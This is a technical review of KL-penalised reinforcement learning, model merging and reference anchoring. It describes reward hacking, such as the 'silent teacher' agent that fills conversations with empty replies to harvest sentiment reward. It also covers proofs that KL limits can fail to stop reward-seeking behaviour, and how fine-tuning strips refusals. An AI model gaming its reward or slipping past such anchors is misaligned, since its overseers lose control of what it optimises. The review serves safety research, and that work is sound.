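| β | Knowledge accuracy (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error (MMLU-Pro) | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Toxicity safety (ToxiGen) | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |
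| 0.1 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 0.3 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.9 | 43.2% | 0.08 | 20.9% | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| 1 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |

An equal merge was more accurate than either parent on MMLU-Pro and had half the instruct model's calibration error. The gain over the instruct model exceeded four points for both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. But the equal merge also lost nearly 40% of the instruct model's instruction-following score. These merges improve on both parents in only some abilities, though Hu and colleagues describe them as improving on both.

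Extrapolation failed badly. At β = −1, Gemma's score on difficult mathematics fell from 56% to 0.6%, and its instruction-following score fell to about 10%. One possible reason is that, by the formula for the logit error, the same change in weights produces an error eight times as large at β = −1 as at β = 0.5. Averaging the logits would avoid this particular error.

Higher ToxiGen scores and lower scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, indicate better safety. Giving the base model 10% of the weight removed about two thirds of Gemma's ToxiGen advantage over its base. Qwen-2.5-7B lost even more, as its ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at β = 0.1, below the base model's 60.3, and then hardly changed. Its WMDP scores stayed between 60.7 and 62.5 across all the merges, compared with 58.4 for the instruct model and 60.8 for the base.

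A sudden drop followed by a flat line is unexpected if the logits change smoothly. Many test items may have been close to the point where the model's answer changes, so a small change in logits reversed a lot of answers at once. Alternatively, the logits may have curved sharply near the instruct model. Differences in how the tests prompted the instruct model and the merges could also produce such a step. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern on other tests. At β = 0.1, its calibration error on GPQA fell from 0.32 to 0.08, close to the base model's 0.06, and its instruction-following score fell from 73% to 39%. Testing averaged logits at β = 0.1 with identical prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

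### The "safety floor" argument

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor". They argue that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public and any merge of a base and an instruct model is at least as safe as the base alone.

The first premise holds for Gemma and Qwen, because someone who wants a less restricted model can already download the base or make the merge themselves. But a company that deploys a merge usually does so in place of the instruct model, so any loss of safety from the merge affects its users. The premise fails for any developer who has kept the base model private.

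The second premise conflicts with the study's results. Every Qwen merge scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and every Gemma merge had a higher hazardous-knowledge score than either parent. These differences are small and may be noise, but the argument is that a merge is inherently as safe as its base, and the mathematics doesn't support this. Even an exact geometric mixture can give a bad answer more often than either parent, as an earlier example showed, and averaged weights have fewer guarantees.

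A merge can also be more dangerous than its base because it is more capable. At β = 0.1, the Gemma merge followed instructions almost as well as the instruct model and solved 55% of the difficult mathematics problems, compared with 16% for the base. If a merge like this also refused fewer dangerous requests, it could give more useful help with them than the base model. Neither safety test measures that combination, since ToxiGen covers hate speech and WMDP measures knowledge.

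Hu and colleagues themselves warn that a merged model needs thorough safety testing before anyone uses it. This warning is better supported than the safety-floor argument.

### Merging with a safe parent to recover refusals

If an aligned model stops refusing harmful requests after a developer fine-tunes it for a new task, averaging its weights with the original model's might restore the refusals. The reference in this case is the original model, which is the safer of the two.

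Fine-tuning can make a model much less safe. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on harmful data reduced the probability that they would open their response with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%.

How much of the original model would a developer need to mix in? If the first-order approximation held and the choice to refuse came down to one token, the geometric mixture would give these refusal rates:

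| Weight β on the safe parent | Refusals fell from 92% to 5% | Refusals fell from 99% to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 94% |

In the first case, refusals return gradually, but in the second they stay rare until β passes about 0.6, then climb from 6% to 94% by β = 0.9. The log-odds change steadily in both cases, but they have to rise much further in the second. An average refusal rate can hide this difference, because a model may refuse some prompts fairly often and others almost never.

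These predictions are hard to check because few published results give refusal rates at several merging weights after harmful fine-tuning. The Gemma and Qwen results, read from the base model towards the instruct model, are discouraging. With 90% of the weight on the safer model, Gemma recovered only about a third of the difference in ToxiGen scores, and Qwen recovered none. But instruction tuning probably changes a model much more than a short fine-tuning run does, so the approximation may work better for short runs.

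Loss of ability can also limit the choice of weight. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) merged original models with versions trained to resist attacks. It gave the more robust version the largest weight, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original's. The chosen weights were between 0.2 and 0.5.

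Merging with a safe parent shrinks everything that fine-tuning changed, including the new skills. Adding a safety vector is an alternative that keeps the fine-tuning changes in full. This vector is a difference in weights meant to capture safety training, and a developer adds it to the fine-tuned model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, reported how often models gave unsafe responses before and after this repair:

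| Fine-tuned for | Before | After adding a safety vector |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% |

The repair worked very well for code and mathematics, but it made the medical model almost three times as likely to respond unsafely. Wu and colleagues say such failures happen because safety is hard to separate from a model's other reasoning. They try to extract a cleaner vector, which they then scale to reduce interference with the task.

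*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a narrower change. Researchers had previously disabled a model's refusals by removing a single refusal-related direction from its weights. The new method does the reverse by transferring the safe parent's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model. *HyperSafe* argues against editing deployed weights at all, since even a repair meant only for safety may damage what the model learned in fine-tuning.

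## When the reference only approximates the trusted policy

Developers usually trust people's behaviour, but the reference μ is a language model trained to predict what people would write. Distance from μ, which we have used so far, is therefore only a proxy for distance from the people's own policy, D (for demonstrator). In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent can stay close to a predictor of D while behaving in ways D never would, and that giving the predictor more data hardly helps.

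### Close to the copy, far from the original

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if A and C are both close to B, they can't be far from each other. KL divergence doesn't obey it, as a coin example in the paper shows. Suppose coin D never lands heads, while coins μ and π each land heads 1% of the time. Then KL(π‖μ) is zero and KL(D‖μ) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(π‖D) is infinite because π sometimes lands heads and D never does.

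The problem remains if D lands heads one time in a billion instead of never. If developers could limit KL(π‖D) to 1 nat, π could land heads at most 5.9% of the time. The same limit on KL(π‖μ) allows up to 36%.

Prediction training makes KL(D‖μ) small, which is the wrong direction for this purpose because it barely penalises μ for giving a little probability to something people never do.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how small a learner can make the divergence in the other direction, KL(learner‖teacher). It assumes that every candidate policy has a finite divergence from the teacher, and that sequences of actions with very large divergences contribute little to the average. The original coin example breaks the first assumption, so the paper's guarantees don't cover a learner that might do something its teacher never does.

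### Imitation by an ideal predictor

The main argument concerns a Bayesian imitator, an idealised predictor that starts with a list of hypotheses about how people behave. Each hypothesis is a program that gives a probability to every possible next action, and each has a prior weight. Whenever a person acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction is an arithmetic mixture, the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, so an action has some probability if any surviving hypothesis gives it some.

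Cohen and colleagues use the broadest version, Solomonoff induction, which includes every program. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The description length of something is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. For example, a short program can specify a million zeros, but a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves.

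The argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions people would never take, because it lacks the data to rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, roughly "search for whatever earns the most reward".
4. An imitator that favours short programs will be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation.

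The conclusion matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which can happen when the reward is imperfect.

### The theorem and its proof

Let E be an event that has never happened before, and pick any level of reward below the maximum. When E happens, some policy exists that earns more than that level from then on and whose KL divergence from μ, over the rest of its lifetime, is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. Δ adds up four lengths:

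- the description length of the reward function
- the description length of E
- the description length of the chosen reward level multiplied by the probability μ gave to the history so far
- a fixed amount of code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 where its proof supports multiplying, so the printed limit is about twice as loose.)

The proof pairs every hypothesis with a second one that runs the original program until E happens and then switches to searching for high reward. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make identical predictions before E, so data observed before then cannot change the ratio between their weights. When E happens, programs that now seek reward therefore have at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. The imitator gives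 every reward-seeking course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

The limit doesn't depend on how safely people behaved or on how long the agent acts. The agent can also save its whole KL budget until E happens by copying μ up to that point.

The amount of training data has only an indirect effect. With more data, simple events that have never happened become harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the time step, because reaching a later step is always a new event. The next power of two is at most twice the current step, and at a trillion steps its exponent takes about six bits to write down, though an agent might have to wait a long time to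 reach it. The third length in the list can also grow, because a longer history has a smaller probability. If that probability is around 2^(−10¹²), writing down the exponent takes about 40 bits, and doubling the data adds roughly one more.

Nobody knows Δ for a real model. The fixed code alone could easily take hundreds of bits. If Δ were 1,000, the switch would use 693 nats, which looks like too much for a single answer, but a long-running agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much after about 70,000 tokens. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.05, the agent would incur a one-time penalty of about 35 points of reward for the switch, while it could keep gaining extra reward for as long as it runs.

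### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, which is weak by current standards. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model served as both the student and the reference μ. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

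A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or, when the penalty was too strong, learned nothing. The team therefore built a policy with a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. At each token, it used an arithmetic mixture of the trained distribution and the reference's, with proportions set by a numerical search to hit a target divergence.

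With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to give empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. The first few empty replies used most of the budget. After that, the base model predicted more of them because they had become the pattern of the conversation, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget on the same switch but managed it only part of the time.

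GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the average divergence per token, but empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

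Cohen and colleagues reason that a policy within 10 nats of the human data could settle on a behaviour only if it appeared in at least about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). They find it implausible that so many teachers would keep saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess about the training data, though a reasonable one. The experiment also has a more mundane explanation than Bayesian caution, since language models readily continue any repeated pattern in their context. Developers would still face the same problem if that explanation were correct.

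The paper acknowledges that its experiment did not test the third premise. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the high reward wasn't what made it simple. The paper also calls the result bad but not catastrophic, and says that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. No later experiment appears to have repeated the test with a stronger model.

### What this means for a geometric mixture

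Suppose the imitator gives a bad course of action a probability of 2^(−Δ), and people would never take it. Mixing with D itself would rule it out at any β above zero. Mixing with the imitator multiplies its probability by only 2^(−βΔ), apart from the effect of π's own exponent and before rescaling:

| Δ, in bits | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
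| 40 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Since the theorem gives a lower limit on the imitator's probability, these are the largest reductions a developer could count on. Rescaling can then undo them. If π takes the bad course all but one time in a million, and the only alternative is a good course, the mixture at Δ = 20 and β = 0.25 still takes the bad one 99.9% of the time.

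Token-level mixing has a further weakness when the reference adapts to the conversation. Suppose π is silent on 99% of its turns, while μ is silent on 1% of opening turns but 95% of turns that follow a long silence. At β = 0.5, the mixture opens with silence half the time. After a long silence, it stays silent 98% of the time, because the reference now also gives silence a high probability. Training led the teacher to exploit the same weakness.

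### References that are wrongly certain

The first premise may not hold for real networks, which can become too certain in unfamiliar situations instead of spreading their probability widely. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in simulated robots, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They fitted neural networks to expert demonstrations, and each network gave a bell curve over actions. The curves narrowed almost to a point away from the demonstrations, where they should have widened because the networks had no data.

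A narrow reference makes the KL penalty very large. The divergence between two bell curves includes the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², where σ is the reference's standard deviation. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats at σ = 0.5 and 50 nats at σ = 0.05. Its gradient also scales with 1/σ², so training pulls the policy hardest towards the reference's guesses where those guesses are worst. In one test, the team kept the reference's means fixed and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and gradients exploded and the policy's returns stalled or collapsed.

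Setting a minimum variance stops the numbers from overflowing but still gives a misleading training signal, and averaging an ensemble of networks didn't fully prevent the narrowing. A Gaussian process worked. It predicts from similarity to stored demonstrations and becomes less certain further away from them. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, policies trained with network-based variances succeeded at most 20% of the time, while using the Gaussian process's variance with the same means raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The Gaussian process took more computation. With 15,000 stored data points, a round of training on another task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

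A geometric mixture is sensitive to the same error. When both distributions are bell curves, the mixture's mean is a weighted average of their means, with each weight proportional to that curve's exponent divided by its variance. If β = 0.25 and the reference's standard deviation is a tenth of the current policy's, the mixture's mean lies 97% of the way from the policy's mean to the reference's. A developer who chose a low β to leave the policy mostly free would instead get a mixture centred close to the reference.

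These experiments are old, and a Gaussian process over robot positions has no ready equivalent for text. They still complicate the theorem, because an overconfident reference might give the reward-seeking course of action far less probability than an ideal imitator would, but it may also assign high probability to something people wouldn't do. It can suppress good actions just as strongly as bad ones.

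### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a more cautious imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
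4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do.

If one hypothesis predicts action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and another predicts 60% and 40%, the imitator chooses A 60% of the time, chooses B 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If E happens while a hypothesis and its reward-seeking twin are both in the set, and the two predict entirely different actions, the imitator always asks for help.

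If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true description of the demonstrator, that description stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it stays there, the imitator never gives an action more probability than D does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from D, so a policy that meets a KL limit relative to the imitator also meets it relative to D. This removes the gap in the coin example. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

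For a geometric mixture, the same inequality holds only if the developer doesn't rescale. Let ρ be the pessimistic imitator's probabilities. Since ρ(y) ≤ D(y), the total of π(y)^(1−β) · ρ(y)^β over any set B of bad responses is at most π(B)^(1−β) · D(B)^β. This removes the division by the normaliser Z in the earlier bound for an exact reference. Without rescaling, mixing token by token also gives the same probability as mixing over whole responses, for any response the system completes without help. But the system would rarely complete a response without help. If 1% of the probability is left over at each token, a 1,000-token response has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing that way.

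### How much help it would need

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if the probability of asking for help at each time step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over unlimited time is finite. Requests for help therefore become rare, though they may never stop. In a toy example, an imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients on behalf of a travel agent. It chose among about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 32,768 time steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help around 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

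The proven limits are much weaker than that result. With equal prior weights, the formula for the toy example limits the sum of cubes to about 10⁵⁰. The paper's bound on bad events while the imitator is in charge is also very loose. With two possible actions, a prior weight of 1% on the true hypothesis and α = 0.0001, it is informative about a single step only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below roughly one in 10^73,000. The KL guarantee relies only on the true hypothesis staying in the set, not on this bound.

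Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the imitator, questioned how many requests it would make. One described a case where one of N hypotheses is true and each false one behaves well except at a single decision, different for each. The imitator has to make a request at every such decision, so the number of requests grows as one over the true hypothesis's prior weight. The commenter thought this weight might be below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen replied that the proven bound is even worse, but that the case is unrealistic because ordinary observations would eliminate large fractions of the false hypotheses at once.

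Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the theory of safe learning, sketched an algorithm for which the number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' total prior weight to the true hypothesis's weight. The objector accepted this for demonstrators who behave predictably, but thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The objector also asked whether waiting for help is always safe, since many systems might stop at the same moment. If an agent runs a power grid, stopping could itself be a disaster.

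Later work strengthened the theoretical case for asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an agent must either query a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, an agent can learn it safely while its rate of requests falls towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when the agent may never see the same situation twice.

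That result assumes the agent can judge how similar two situations are and transfer what it knows between them. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the average shortfall per step falls to about 3% of its initial scale in one dimension, but only to 53% in ten. Language models represent text in thousands of dimensions. The theorem also applies to an agent that learns from a mentor and does not cover reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

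### Whether anyone could build it

The pessimistic imitator, like Solomonoff induction, requires far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version to test. An ensemble of language models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think it covers every relevant possibility. The robot ensembles that stayed overconfident in unfamiliar places suggest that an ensemble can miss some of these possibilities.

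Consensus sampling, the abstaining algorithm described earlier, runs on a handful of ordinary models. But Kalai and colleagues guarantee safety only relative to the safest models in the group. If those are all predictors trained on the same human text, they may all give some probability to the same inhuman behaviour. The algorithm is most cautious when set to trust only one model, but then a single hostile model can force it to abstain every time. The pessimistic imitator has a similar weakness, since one plausible but contrary hypothesis is enough to make it ask for help.

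Even a reference that matched the trusted policy exactly would limit what the agent could achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people couldn't do themselves. Another reader thought rewards might extend to new situations no better than examples of normal behaviour do. The first reader disagreed, arguing that one can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have tried the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect their approach to allow "decently superhuman" performance without catastrophe, but offer no route to the best performance possible.

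A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a policy's output looks normal at several scales. For example, each token in a transcript full of empty turns might look normal, but a one-line summary of the transcript would look very strange. Nobody in the discussion had tried this, but it would be much easier to test than the pessimistic imitator.

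## Wrong rewards, long training runs and moving references

Even if the reference matches the trusted policy exactly, a flawed reward can still mislead training. Anchoring limits reward hacking if the reward is fairly accurate near the reference and its worst errors lie further away. How far the policy can safely move from the reference depends on the size and pattern of those errors, and on whether the reference stays fixed.

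### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. As they trained a policy to raise the proxy score, the gold score rose and then fell.

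With d as the square root of KL(π‖μ), and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

- d · (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning
- d · (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

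At any given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without one. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model.

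These experiments are old, but a recent one helps explain where the peak lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the useful KL budget K to the number of preference comparisons M. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

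σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Picking the best of n random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ gains roughly σ√(2 log n) and uses about log n nats. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so beyond a certain point the data contain no information about which response is better. The useful budget therefore grows very slowly, and increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, adds only about 6.2 nats.

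In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost equally well. The tests trained no policies and only selected or reweighted samples from the reference, with at most 8,192 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so developers can't apply the budget directly to reinforcement learning.

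### When the errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−sx). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors have such tails. They treat the measured reward as true value plus an error. Their construction changes the reference as follows:

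1. Choose a high reward threshold t.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all responses with rewards above t by the same factor, so that they add up to c/t.
3. Scale down all the other probabilities by a common factor.

Each response above the threshold earns more than t, so giving these responses a total probability of c/t adds about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor in step 2. If the measured reward has a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, a policy can make an arbitrarily large gain in measured reward with almost no divergence. If true value has a light tail, its average under this policy must stay close to its average under the reference.

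Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The policy raises this to 1/t^0.8, slightly more than step 2 requires, so that the gain keeps growing:

| Threshold t | Chance under μ | Chance under π | KL(π‖μ), in nats | Gain in average reward under π | Gain under the mixture, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 250 | 0.057 | 6 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 63,000 | 0.0005 | 24 | 0.01 |
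| 10⁹ | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 16 million | 0.000003 | 95 | 0.001 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy μ, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty τ. Its exact solution would divide by the sum of μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), which is infinite at every τ.

### What mixing does to the construction

Mixing with the reference removes nearly all of the gain in the table, because the reference gives the extreme responses such tiny probabilities. But this policy was not designed to survive mixing. For a general limit, suppose that rewards are never negative. The inequality behind the earlier bound on bad events then shows that the mixture's average reward is at most

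(average of r^(1/β) under μ)^β / Z.

At β = 0.5, this requires the average squared reward under the reference, which is 3 in the example. The mixture's average reward is therefore at most √3/Z, or about 1.73 when the policies are close, compared with 1.5 for the reference. At β = 0.25, the formula requires the average fourth power, which is infinite here, so it no longer gives an upper bound. For example, a policy could raise the chance of a reward above t to 1/t^0.1. As t grows, the policy's divergence from the reference still tends to zero, though very slowly, while the mixture's average reward grows without limit.

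In this example, β must exceed one third to give a finite limit, but most of the weights that worked best in Nash-MD-PG were lower. For some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, the average of every power is finite, so any positive β gives a finite limit. In all these cases, the limit applies only to responses drawn from the exact mixture, not to those from a policy trained with it.

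### How likely the heavy-tailed case is

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Rewards for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched directly for token sequences that earned high rewards. If the model had produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. A stronger search might find better sequences.

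Bounding the reward rules out the theorem's unlimited gains. A preference model's win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Nash-MD avoids the problem automatically. But a bound can misrepresent the task. Financial returns have heavy tails, for example, and clipped rewards would give a trading agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues proved that true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Suppose true value follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses whose true value is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then mostly picks responses with large errors, so the average true value never gets much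 above 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains the falling curves Gao and colleagues measured.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Much current training uses a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an answer. These rewards are bounded, but a verifier may accept some wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor. The share of wrong answers among them is therefore the same as under the reference.

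Suppose 10% of the reference's responses are correct and another 2% are wrong but accepted by the verifier. At every penalty strength, one in six accepted answers is wrong. If acceptance earns one point, wrong accepted answers make up 4.5% of all responses at τ = 1, 8.4% at τ = 0.5, and nearly 17% as the penalty vanishes. Mixing the optimum with the reference strengthens the penalty, so fewer wrong answers are accepted, but they still make up one in six accepted answers.

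Ordinary training can raise or lower this share. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, where they could compute every probability exactly. The share began at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all of them, the share averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%.

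All 64 problems share one set of weights, so when a wrong answer earns reward on one problem it becomes more likely on the others, and when it fails it becomes less likely. This effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. A trick that works on nearly every prompt can therefore spread much further than expected from its frequency under the reference.

### How drift builds up over repeated rounds

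Developers often train in rounds and use the latest policy as the next round's reference. Let L(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)) be the policy's log-ratio to the original reference, ignoring constants that are the same for every response. If each round reaches its optimum for a fixed reward r, then

L_next = L + r/τ.

After k rounds, L is kr/τ, the same as after one round with a penalty of τ/k. Ten rounds at τ = 0.5 therefore give the same result as a single round at τ = 0.05. Each round stays close to its own reference, but nothing limits the total movement across rounds.

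Now anchor each round to a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the original reference, with weight β on the original. The mixture shrinks the previous log-ratio before the reward adds to it:

L_next = (1−β)L + r/τ.

L stops changing when βL = r/τ, so it converges to r/(τβ). After k rounds, it has covered a fraction 1 − (1−β)^k of the distance from its starting value to this limit.

For a numerical case, suppose the original reference gives a bad answer one time in a million and a good one otherwise. A flawed reward scores the bad answer 0.1 points higher, and τ = 0.1, so each round adds 1 to the bad answer's log-odds:

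| Rounds | Anchored to the latest policy only | β = 0.05 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 0.005% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.8% | 0.005% |

A weight of 0.05, the value α-SPIN used, delays the failure here by about nine rounds but does not prevent it. In the limit, the bad answer's probability is below one half only if β is above about 0.07.

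The same result applies when a developer uses two KL penalties, one of strength τ₁ towards the latest policy and one of strength τ₂ towards the original. As shown earlier, their sum acts like a single penalty of strength τ₁ + τ₂ towards a mixture of the two policies. The weight on the original is τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂), so L converges to r/τ₂. The penalty towards the latest policy slows the drift, but only the penalty towards the original limits it in the long run.

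If developers replace the reward model between rounds, a mixed anchor also lets the effects of mistaken earlier rewards fade. At β = 0.25, a reward's effect shrinks to about 6% of its original size after ten rounds. When each round is anchored only to the latest policy, the effect stays at full strength until a later reward reverses it.

### Resetting the reference can still help

The recursion holds when each round reaches its exact optimum, but real training can end somewhere better or worse. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a fixed reference at τ = 0.06 with one reset to the current policy every 200 steps at τ = 0.3. By the recursion, five rounds at 0.3 should match one long round at 0.06. The measured rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the policy with resets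 scored much higher under a gold reward model.

They repeated the comparison on Reddit summaries with four models, tuning the penalty for each method. The gold model judged how often the policies beat the human-written summaries:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

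Ackermann and colleagues explain the gains by what happens during each round of training. At first the reward rises quickly and the gradient, which measures how much small changes in the weights affect the reward, is large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region. They argue that true quality varies smoothly between similar responses, so a sharp peak in measured reward is probably an error. In their runs, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the gradient shrank. A reset then starts the next round from this better point.

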